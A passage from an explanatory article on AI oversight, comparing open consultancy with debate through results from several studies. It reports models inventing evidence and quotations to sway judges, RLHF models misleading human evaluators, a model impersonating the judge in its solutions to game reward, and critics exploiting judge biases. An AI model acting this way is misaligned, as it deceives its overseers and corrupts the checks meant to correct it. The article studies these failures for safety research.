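|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before RL | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and its own clean examples | Before RL | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | Before RL | −45.1% | −16.4% |
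| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps of RL | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples and penalty | After 200 steps of RL | −72.1% | −60.5% |

Without the penalty, the improvements faded once RL began. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples stayed somewhat better than the others, but they too drifted back towards the forbidden techniques. Sometimes a model listed the prohibited techniques in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument.

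The penalty's effect lasted because it changed what earned reward, but the penalty also made the prosecutors less persuasive. Under the original reward, the average belief shift grew by about 76% for the smaller model (from 0.49 to 0.86) and 132% for the larger one (from 0.37 to 0.86). With guidance and the penalty, it grew by only 27.3% and 26.0%. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised these figures to 31.0% and 48.5%.

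Most of the improvement came from less coercion, while distortion and invention were harder to remove. The form of the penalty may be partly responsible. The audit records only whether a technique appears in a trial, so a prosecutor that invents six exhibits loses the same 0.3 as one that invents one. Invention still increases the prosecutor's net reward if it raises the juror's final probability by more than 0.3.

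The penalty also relies on an auditor that can read the evidence. Overseers who could check every claim against a complete file would have less need of a consultant. If they can check only part of what the consultant says, as with the quotation checker in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the consultant could invent the rest without being penalized.

When the team also trained the prosecutor during RL to label claims as true or false, it became nearly perfect at spotting inventions but used almost as many misaligned techniques as before. The claims were real evidence, paraphrases of it, real evidence with one detail changed, and the prosecutor's own inventions. This mix kept the prosecutor from passing the test by looking only at length or style. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned techniques without much improving the prosecutor's ability to spot inventions.

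This result is evidence that the inventions were not mainly honest mistakes. If they had been, a model that could reliably spot them should have made fewer. The reward appears to matter more than the model's ability to spot them.

The pattern held for a larger, 14-billion-parameter prosecutor, and the remedies worked about as well relative to one another when a model from another company played the juror. All the prosecutors were still small by the standards of 2026, and no human jurors took part.

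### What changes when the side is fixed

The prosecutor has to argue for conviction in every trial. When the real evidence is weak, it can argue honestly and lose, or it can invent something. A consultant that chose its own side could instead earn a high reward honestly by arguing for acquittal. Because the prosecutor doesn't have this option, these trials may overstate how much such a consultant would invent.

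The results are still a warning for open consultancy. If a trained consultant can use invented evidence to bring a sceptical judge to 96%, and could do the same for the opposite answer, the reward no longer favours the truth. Wei and colleagues trained only prosecutors, so nobody knows whether a defender could do as well.

The form of the reward would also matter more if the model could choose which side to argue. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 10% chance of guilt. An AI rewarded for the change in the judge's belief can gain up to 0.9 by arguing for guilt but at most 0.1 by arguing for innocence, so it will tend to pick the side the judge doubts. If the reward is instead the judge's final probability for the AI's side, as in Roger's proposal, it starts at 0.9 for innocence and 0.1 for guilt, so the AI will tend to pick the side the judge already favours. When the side is fixed,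 the two rewards differ only by a constant, so they have the same effect on training.

Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics, helps explain where the prosecutor's reward came from. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its training experiments on it. In the theory, a speaker announces a rule for what it will reveal in each situation, and a rational listener takes that rule into account. On average, the listener's belief after hearing the speaker must then equal its belief beforehand.

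For example, suppose 10% of defendants are guilty and a juror convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor could make a damning case against every guilty defendant and one in nine of the innocent. In 100 trials, that would be 10 guilty and 10 innocent people. A juror who knows this rule would put the chance of guilt at 50% in those 20 trials and at zero in the other 80. The prosecutor would get 20 convictions, twice the number of guilty defendants, but the juror's average estimate of guilt across all 100 trials would still be 10%.

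A prosecutor facing such a juror could not earn anything on average by shifting the juror's belief. If the sceptical juror's initial 10% estimate of guilt was accurate, the whole average rise to 96% came from misjudging the prosecutor. If more than a tenth of the defendants were guilty, part of the rise was justified. A juror that learned from its mistakes would also have begun to discount the prosecutor's claims, but this one stayed the same throughout training.

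Cheng and You also fixed the speaker's side, by giving it a claim to argue on a controversial topic. The listener stated its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward was how far the listener moved towards the claim, whether or not the claim was true. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 examples, using two standard RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table shows how many points the model moved each listener, on average, over three rounds.

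| Listener | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Training made the speaker more persuasive even with listeners it had not trained with, so it had learned more than the quirks of one judge. Learning such quirks could lead a consultant free to choose its side to pick the false one. But the choice of listener made more difference than the training. The untrained speaker moved Mistral-7B more than three times as far as the trained speaker moved the listener it had trained with.

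Cheng and You report that the trained speaker learned to include more information in its arguments. They looked at persuasion gains and types of strategy, and an invented statistic can look just like a real one in such an analysis. Their results therefore don't show whether the added information was true, or whether this outcome was better than the one in the Old Bailey trials.

Two other projects also fix the side that the persuader argues for. *ToMAP* (2025) describes a persuader rewarded for how far the listener shifts towards a given claim. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses 1,800 training scenarios, each of which sets the persuader's goal. A fixed goal suits researchers who want to measure persuasive skill, but it prevents the persuader from choosing a side, which open consultancy requires.

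All these experiments also use language models as listeners. In Cheng and You's study, 45 people reviewed 149 transcripts and found that the listener's opinions mostly changed in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) applies a stricter test, comparing models' judgements with records of which arguments had persuaded people, and finds only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotion. A made-up exhibit gives an argument signs of credibility, so training against model jurors may reward it more than training against people would.

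### Training on human approval, where the model picks its answer

Roger noted that RLHF closely resembles open consultancy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions with known answers to test RLHF's effects.

The questions came from QuALITY, the benchmark in Roger's main prediction. Each had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model was a version of Llama-2-7B that the team had first trained to imitate human answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' experiments. It picked an option and wrote an argument for it.

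The team trained separate copies with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, collected by Khan and colleagues. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. The team then hired 35 people to evaluate the outputs on 250 questions. These evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, so they had more information than a judge who can't see the text.

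In a second task, the model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. The table shows what changed after training.

| | Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
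|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but the outputs were barely more correct. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

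These figures also allow a rough estimate of how acceptance of right answers changed. Approval counts all the answers evaluators accept, right or wrong, while the error rate counts the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject. If half the model's answers were right both before and after training, then training with the first reward model led evaluators to accept wrong answers about 22 points more often and right answers about 10 points less often. With Chatbot Arena's, they accepted wrong answers about 17 points more often and right answers about 2 points more often.

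That counts against Roger's expectation that the truth's advantage would grow with training, at least on a log-odds scale. With the first reward model, the advantage shrank on any scale, since acceptance of right answers fell while acceptance of wrong ones rose. The comparison is imperfect because it covers only the answers the model chose and doesn't set arguments for both sides of the same question against each other.

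On a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the model picked the same wrong answer before and after training, but training made its argument more persuasive. At first it argued vaguely that publishers would save money. After training, it supplied made-up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. In other cases, the untrained model switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model stayed consistent.

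Accuracy hardly moved, so the experiment gives no sign that rewarding approval pushes a model towards the truth or, in general, towards falsehood. The steady average could hide the model switching to the right answer on some questions and to whatever looked better on others. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved and the model misled evaluators far less often, so the training method itself could produce better choices.

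The model's beliefs are harder to establish. Llama-2-7B was a weak reader by later standards, and it may have sincerely believed many of its wrong answers. In that case it was still arguing for the side it believed, but more skilfully. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading outputs from the model's internal activity, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own programming model, the method did little better than chance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats such a result as the detector failing to carry over from one task to another, which leaves open whether the model has some internal sign that its output is wrong.

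## What happens when models that choose their own answers are trained through debate

The models that invented evidence for an Old Bailey juror had no opponent to contradict them. In a debate, the defence could have pointed out that pubs had no surveillance video before 1914. If opponents reliably expose inventions like this, rewarding a model for convincing the judge should discourage them, and a model that chooses its own answer should learn to pick one it can defend against objections. An early training experiment assigned each debater a side, so it could test how an opponent changes the arguments but not the choice of answer.

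### Training on assigned sides

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to debate copies of itself about the QuALITY stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had trained on earlier human verdicts, and the only parts of the story it saw were the passages the debaters quoted. For comparison, the team trained a consultant the same way, but with a randomly assigned side and no opponent.

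At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The team played out the rest of the debate from each one and used the judge's final confidence in that side as the speech's reward. Training then made the speech with the higher reward more likely. Because both speeches defended the same side, this could teach the model how to argue but not which side to pick. The team also tried using the log odds of the judge's confidence as the reward, which is the scale Roger prefers, but a debater trained this way won 42% of its debates against one trained on the confidence itself.

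Over training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on its debates rose by 4 percentage points. The consultant also became more persuasive, with its win rate rising from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The judge was right in 68% of consultancies on average over the training run. If that figure held at both the start and end, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 68% for correct answers and from 18% to 32% for incorrect ones. The consultant would then have improved equally at defending true and false answers. These rates are too far below 100% for a ceiling effect to have hidden a growing advantage for correct answers. Roger expected that advantage to grow in log odds, but it would have fallen from about 1.7 to 1.5.

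In debate, the 4-point rise in accuracy means that the correct side won more often after training, so a debater free to choose its answer would then have had slightly more reason to pick the correct one.

After training, the debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though its results varied so much that the drop was barely significant. Nearly everything the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. When Arnesen and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, judge the arguments, the debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This fits Khan's view that a lone consultant learns what works on its own judge.

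But debate seems to have worked better than a single consultancy mostly because the judge heard a case for both answers. The opponent's replies, the refutation on which Irving and colleagues had based their proposal, seem to have added very little. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, led to equally accurate verdicts. The judge was 77% accurate in debate and 75% accurate when it read speeches by two consultants side by side, one for each answer. Accuracy was 72% when the judge scored the two consultants separately and the team averaged the scores.

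### A proposer and a critic

Later teams let one model, the proposer, work out its own answer and argue for it. A critic responds, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. The proposer is like the protagonist in open debate, but the critic, unlike the antagonist, does not have to defend a particular alternative. This setup therefore also works for questions with any number of possible answers, such as mathematics problems.

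The judge's task also changes from picking one of two answers to ruling on a single one, as in consultancy. The judge could then accept almost every proposal or reject almost every one. A critic gives the proposer more reason to choose the right answer only if its objections reduce the chance of acceptance more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Elasky and colleagues tested this condition, without training any models, when they compared debate with open consultancy. They also ran a version in which the judge saw only the proposed answer.

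In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying correct answers and a score for identifying incorrect ones. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375. The table gives their results after they added mathematics problems.

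| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
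| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate was clearly better than consultancy in five of the eight comparisons. But in all three mathematics comparisons, debate was no better than showing the judge the answer alone. Letting the proposer defend its answer made the judge perform worse there, and adding a critic fully reversed this in only one comparison and partly in another.

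When debate helped on code and logic, it did so mostly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. The rate at which the judge accepted them fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected correct answers about as often as before. In training, this would reduce the reward for arguing for a wrong answer.

One programming task asked for a tree with *n* nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge checked the supplied examples and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge traced a case with three nodes and a total of 3 and rejected the program. That case is impossible because the minimum for three nodes is 5.

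Such an objection helps only if the judge checks it. In another task, the critic correctly said that a program failed when *n* was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks that wrongly said the program had a special case for zero, and dismissed the objection. In the two code pairings that gained nothing from debate, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues also found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in these two pairings it was not.

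A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic free to agree makes the setup a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The reward Elasky and colleagues planned for training would give the two models nothing for agreeing, and would penalise both for agreeing on a wrong answer. On questions without an answer key, though, the penalty would depend on a judge who has just heard both models say the answer is right.

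### Training the proposer against a critic

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues trained a model that chose its own answers. The proposer, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition mathematics problems. The critic was the same model with a different prompt, and its job was to show that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge stayed fixed during training and voted eight times. The proposer's reward was *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

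The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with the same judge but no critic. Like RLHF, this is close to trained open consultancy. The team used an answer key to measure accuracy but not to reward either model.

At its best, the proposer trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems. The lone model solved 72.6% and a model trained directly on the answer key solved 77.3%, so training with the critic closed about 45% of the gap between them. The two-point gain is small, and the team warns that its statistics overstate the certainty of the results because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

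The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. The lone model's accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, whereas the accuracy of the proposer with a critic levelled off. Someone without an answer key would not know when to stop training the lone model.

The lone model had learned to write comments into its solutions that posed as the judge or as a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and wrote in an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer with a critic did not learn to impersonate anyone, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

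A fake verdict supports any answer equally well, so a model that relies on one gains little by solving the problem. Its accuracy can therefore fall even if it never prefers an answer it believes is wrong. Roger expects open consultancy to fail in this kind of tie.

Learning to fool the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The lone model's reward from the judge fell less on new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a consultant can learn its judge's weaknesses from few examples, which makes it less likely to stay ignorant of them, as Roger hopes it will.

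The team also tried showing the judge two solutions by the lone model side by side and rewarding the one the judge preferred, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. This is a reason for caution about the results of Arnesen and colleagues, whose judges did well with two consultants side by side, because they used that format only to test the consultants, not to train them.

The critic apparently had to be trained too, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than the lone model's. But in best-of-N experiments cited by Kenton and colleagues, another team found that adding a critic raised accuracy, while optimising the critic added little.

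The comparison with the lone model is imperfect because the proposer learned more slowly. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower learning could also delay the exploitation of the judge, so a lone model trained at the same reduced rate would be a fairer comparison. Other evidence suggests that the critic did matter. When the judge could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in under fifty words, it stayed most reliable if the proposer could reply to the critic, less reliable if the proposer could not reply, and least reliable with no critic.

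### A critic that exploits the judge

The critic could also fool the judge. The judge favoured long replies, so when the critic had no word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They got their main results by limiting the critic to 50–150 words, and they think that without a restriction of this kind, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge. But a limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error.

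Even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, the restricted critic rarely conceded by the end of training, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections identified steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. It often made up quotations when it argued in front of the weakened judge.

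The developers accept this because they intend to discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. But the same model plays both roles. As it learns to propose answers that survive criticism, it also learns to attack solutions whether or not they are right, which is close to the training in deception that Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid. No one knows whether habits from the critic's role affect the proposer's choices.

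Kenton and colleagues discuss another team's concurrent experiment, which used easier mathematics problems and, again, a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. To see how both can happen together, suppose 70% of the proposer's answers are correct.

| | Judge accepts correct answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Judge accuracy |
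|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge, no critic | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 74% |
| Judge misled by a harsh critic | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 55% |

The critic makes the verdicts much less accurate, because the judge now rejects most correct answers. But a correct answer now raises the proposer's chance of acceptance by 30 points instead of 20, so the proposer has more reason to find one. The proposer learns from the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers, and a critic that argued equally convincingly against both would eventually eliminate that difference.

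All of these training experiments used language models as judges, and people may benefit more than models do from hearing an opposing debater. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned answers to questions about science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after it, but did not improve after a consultancy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These debaters had no training in persuasion, so the study does not show whether people would resist a critic that had learned to bluff.

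### Telling the proposer to be wrong

One part of the experiment by Kenton and colleagues is more relevant to which answer a model chooses. They told the proposer to give a wrong final answer, then trained it as before, with the judge's votes as the only reward.

At first the proposer followed the instruction to give a wrong answer, but often clumsily. It jumped to answers that its own working did not support, and sometimes revealed the instruction, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. This happened both with the critic and, when the judge had its usual abilities, without one. The critic mainly kept the judge reliable afterwards.

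This supports Roger's claim that rewarding a model for convincing the judge can lead it to stop arguing for wrong answers, even with no opponent. Correct solutions were probably the easier way to win. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, which gave correct answers an advantage they might not have on questions the judge can't solve. With the weakened judge, the lone model's accuracy also rose at first, but then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge.

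An instruction in a prompt is easier to overcome than an aim a model learned in earlier training. The team calls this a relatively mild test and leaves learned misbehaviour to future work. A scheming model might also avoid trying the honest answers that would earn more reward, while the model in this test had no reason to resist its training.

### Ability, persuasion and belief

Apart from that test, the rise in correct answers is weak evidence of whether the proposer argues for what it believes. When a mathematics problem has many possible answers, a proposer that argues for one it doesn't believe will seldom be right by accident. The proposer's accuracy is therefore roughly *k* × *h*, where *k* is the share of problems on which it believes the right answer and *h* is how often it argues for what it believes.

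The 74.7% accuracy of the proposer trained with a critic could come from a model that knows 74.7% of the answers and always argues for them, or from one that knows 83% and argues for them 90% of the time. Similarly, the lone model's 72.6% could come from knowing 72.6% and always arguing for them, or from knowing 83% and arguing for them 87.5% of the time. Training might raise *k* by teaching mathematics, or *h* by changing what the model chooses to argue, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate reached a higher peak because a more reliable judge let the model keep learning mathematics for longer before it turned to persuasion.

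Other measures can improve through persuasion alone. The proposer's reward, for example, rises whenever the judge accepts more answers, right or wrong. Persuasion alone cannot raise accuracy against an answer key, but it can produce an argument that has little to do with how the model reached its answer. In pilot debates on recent olympiad problems, Elasky and colleagues found models giving correct final answers after nonsensical steps. A judge who accepts such a solution gets the right answer but does not learn from the argument why the model chose it.

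The reverse can also happen, when a model identifies the right answer but cannot convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately with the answer key, against solutions from a fixed model. It learned fairly well when rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or that it was too unlikely to change its verdict. With such a judge, a proposer could identify the right answer and still struggle to earn reward by arguing for it.

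## How the side-selection rule changes what the judge ends up believing

A judge can learn something from which answer an AI argues for, even before reading the argument, but how much the judge learns depends on the side-selection rule. If the judge knows that a consultant argues for what it believes, the judge can treat the consultant's choice as an expert's opinion, whereas a side picked by coin toss gives no information about which answer is right.

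### What the choice of side tells a judge

Suppose a judge thinks answer A is 60% likely to be correct and answer B 40%. The consultant knows more than the judge and believes the correct answer 84% of the time, whether that is A or B. It announces that it will argue for B.

If the consultant argues for what it believes, it chooses B 84% of the time when B is correct and 16% of the time when A is correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is correct is now

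(0.4 × 0.84) / (0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.16) = 0.336 / 0.432 ≈ 78%

The judge should therefore switch to B before hearing the argument. If a coin toss assigns the consultant to B, the judge's confidence in B stays at 40%, because the toss does not depend on which answer is correct. A consultant that always argues for the judge's favourite argues for A even if A is wrong, so the judge's confidence in A stays at 60%.

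Often the judge won't know which rule the consultant follows. The last row of the table is for a consultant who is equally likely to be sincere or a flatterer.

| How the consultant picks its side | Probability of A if it argues for A | Probability of B if it argues for B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 60% | 40% |
| Its own belief | 89% | 78% |
| The judge's favourite | 60% | It never argues for B |
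| Belief or flattery, equally likely | 70% | 78% |

A flatterer never disagrees with the judge, so a judge unsure whether an adviser is a flatterer or a sincere expert can give disagreement full weight but should discount agreement. If the judge mistakes a flatterer for a sincere expert, its confidence in A rises from 60% to 89%, even though the flatterer only repeated the judge's own opinion.

A consultant that picks the answer it expects to convince the judge falls between one that argues sincerely and one that flatters. Its choice is informative only to the extent that the correct answer is easier to argue for. If this rule leads it to the correct answer 70% of the time, whichever answer the judge favours, its choice of B should bring the judge's confidence in B to 61%.

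In open debate, the protagonist's choice gives the judge the same information as a consultant's, provided the judge knows which debater chose. In fully open debate, two debaters may both choose B. If they formed their beliefs independently, the judge should be 95% confident in B. But two copies of one model mostly share their mistakes, so when they agree, the judge's confidence should be only slightly above the 78% that one debater's choice would justify.

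The argument itself then gives the judge more evidence. Suppose the consultant finds a strong argument for 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and only a weak argument for the rest.

| Probability of B | Coin toss picked B | Consultant believes B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 40% | 78% |
| After a strong argument | 46% | 82% |
| After a weak argument | 18% | 54% |

If the consultant is sincere, the judge should accept whichever answer the consultant argues for, A or B, even when the argument is weak. A perfectly rational judge would therefore follow this consultant every time. It would be right on 84% of questions and catch none of the consultant's mistakes.

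### How judges respond to an AI that argues for its own answer

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues measured this response with prompted models on their nine tasks. In three, the AI could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In five, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the AI and the judge had the same information, and one used images that both could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only one that could judge the image questions.

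With assigned sides, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three types of task. The comparison with a judge working alone was less favorable to debate. When an article was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was more accurate after a debate than alone, but reading the article would have helped them more. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made the other two judges less accurate.

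In the open protocols, the team had the AI argue for the answer it gave when asked directly. That answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of questions with shared information and 71% of image questions.

Judges followed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, so their verdicts were very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, judges followed the protagonist less often, and their verdicts were slightly less accurate when it was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. Over all questions, open consultancy led to more accurate verdicts on the tasks with a hidden article. On the other tasks, the two protocols were about equal for the strongest judge, while weaker judges did worse with debate.

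The judges gave their verdicts in assigned consultancy, where they had no way to know when the consultant believed its side, so they can't have reasoned as in the Bayes example. Either the arguments convinced them or they tended to trust any consultant.

These results also don't show whether truth is easier to argue for, because Roger's claim is about the two answers to the same question, and the right and wrong answers here belong to different questions.

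The first version of the study mistakenly selected transcripts by the judge model's direct answer instead of the consultant's. The team checked its code and found the error after Roger remarked that weak judges would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant. Because of the error, the open consultant argued for whatever the judge model would have answered, so the study accidentally tested flattery. Roger noticed that on tasks without a hidden article, judges did about as well as they did alone, as Bayes' rule predicts for a flatterer.

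After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the consultant's own direct answers, and more accurate than they were in open debate. Accuracy in open debate hardly changed, because the correction only changed which debater counted as the protagonist.

### The trade-off between right and wrong choices

Whether open debate or open consultancy produces more correct verdicts depends on how often the AI is right. Kenton and colleagues show the split between right and wrong choices only in a chart, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that in consultancy the judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, and that in debate the figures are 80% and 50%.

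If the AI is right on a share *p* of questions, judge accuracy is 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) in consultancy and 0.8*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) in debate. Compared with consultancy, debate lowers accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and raises it by 30 when the AI is wrong, so the two are equal when *p* is 75%. The table uses the three rates at which Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly, and adds a case in which it is right half the time. The last column shows how accurate the judge would be if it always accepted the AI's choice.

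| How often the AI is right | Open consultancy | Open debate | Always accepting its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 82% | 76% | 88% |
| 84% | 79% | 75% | 84% |
| 71% | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% | 50% |

With these numbers, debate does better than simply trusting the AI only when the AI is right less than about 71% of the time. Someone who just wants answers from a sincere and capable AI would do best to accept its answers without using a judge.

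Training changes the comparison between consultancy and debate, because the AI's incentive to choose the correct answer depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a difference of 10 points. In debate, it accepts 80% and 50%, a difference of 30 points. Debate therefore gives the AI three times as much incentive to choose the correct answer, however often it is right to begin with. If the AI is right 84% of the time, then out of 100 questions consultancy would reward about 13 wrong answers and debate 8. However, debate would also reject 17 right answers, compared with 8 in consultancy.

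### Training a judge who has reason to trust the consultant

If training succeeds, the consultant becomes more reliable, so the judge has good reason to trust its choice of side. That trust weakens the reward signal, as Roger warned.

Suppose the consultant is now right 99% of the time and the judge knows this. The judge again starts at 40% for B, and strong and weak arguments are as common as before. A strong argument for B raises the judge's belief in B to 98.8%, and a weak one raises it to 95.7%. On average, arguing for B earns the consultant 0.6 percentage points more when B is correct than when it is wrong. If the judge instead scores the argument as if a coin toss had picked B, a strong argument moves that belief to 46% and a weak one to 18%. Arguing for B then earns the consultant 5.6 points more when B is correct, a gap about nine times as large.

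*Open consultancy* describes how to train a judge to score arguments without treating the consultant's choice of side as evidence. The developers collect questions with known answers, similar to those the judge will face later, and train a consultant to argue for randomly chosen sides. At the same time, they train the judge to guess whether the side it hears is correct. The judge learns how convincing arguments for correct and incorrect answers usually sound, but because the sides are random, it can't learn that a consultant's choice is informative. It may still struggle later if a consultant that picks its own side argues in unfamiliar ways.

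Rewarding log odds is another possible remedy. For a judge who applies Bayes' rule exactly, trust in the consultant adds the same amount to the log odds of whichever side it picks, so the gap between a strong and a weak argument doesn't shrink. But this requires a judge who can tell 98.8% from 95.7%, since one who answers 99% every time gives no useful signal in either probability or log odds.

Telling a judge to be more careful may not help much. Kenton and colleagues found that asking model judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict tended to lower their accuracy or make no difference. They suspect weak judges who rely on their own reasoning disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

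Julian Michael raised a related problem in his reply to Roger. Once a model is reasonably trustworthy, judges may stop paying attention and defer too early. He suggested concentrating supervision on the cases where the model makes mistakes, which would bring the mix of right and wrong answers closer to even.

### The case for an even split

Michael also defended his team's even split between correct and incorrect sides. Its purpose was to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each method of supervision, and he did not intend anyone to use this form of consultancy to answer real questions.

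A judge who already knows that the consultant is right 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty left to resolve, compared with one bit when two answers are equally likely. This makes a difference between two methods harder to detect. If the AIs start with different accuracies, researchers also have to correct for this before comparing judge accuracy. Michael thought that human judges might also find it harder to stay calibrated.

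The even split also gives the judge more arguments for wrong answers, which are the cases that matter most for oversight. In 200 assigned consultancies, the judge hears 100 of them. A consultant that argues for its own belief and is right 84% of the time would provide only 32.

Michael agreed that open consultancy is a good baseline, but thought it should be compared with a form of debate in which the model also chooses its answer. He could imagine consultancy catching up with debate during training, which experiments with an even split and preselected answers would not show. Roger accepted the even split for testing whether debate works properly, but not for deciding how best to use an untrusted expert.

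Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias* that people who know an AI is usually right may become worse at noticing when it is wrong. An even split can't show this either, because a consultant that is right only half the time gives people no reason to trust it.

### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

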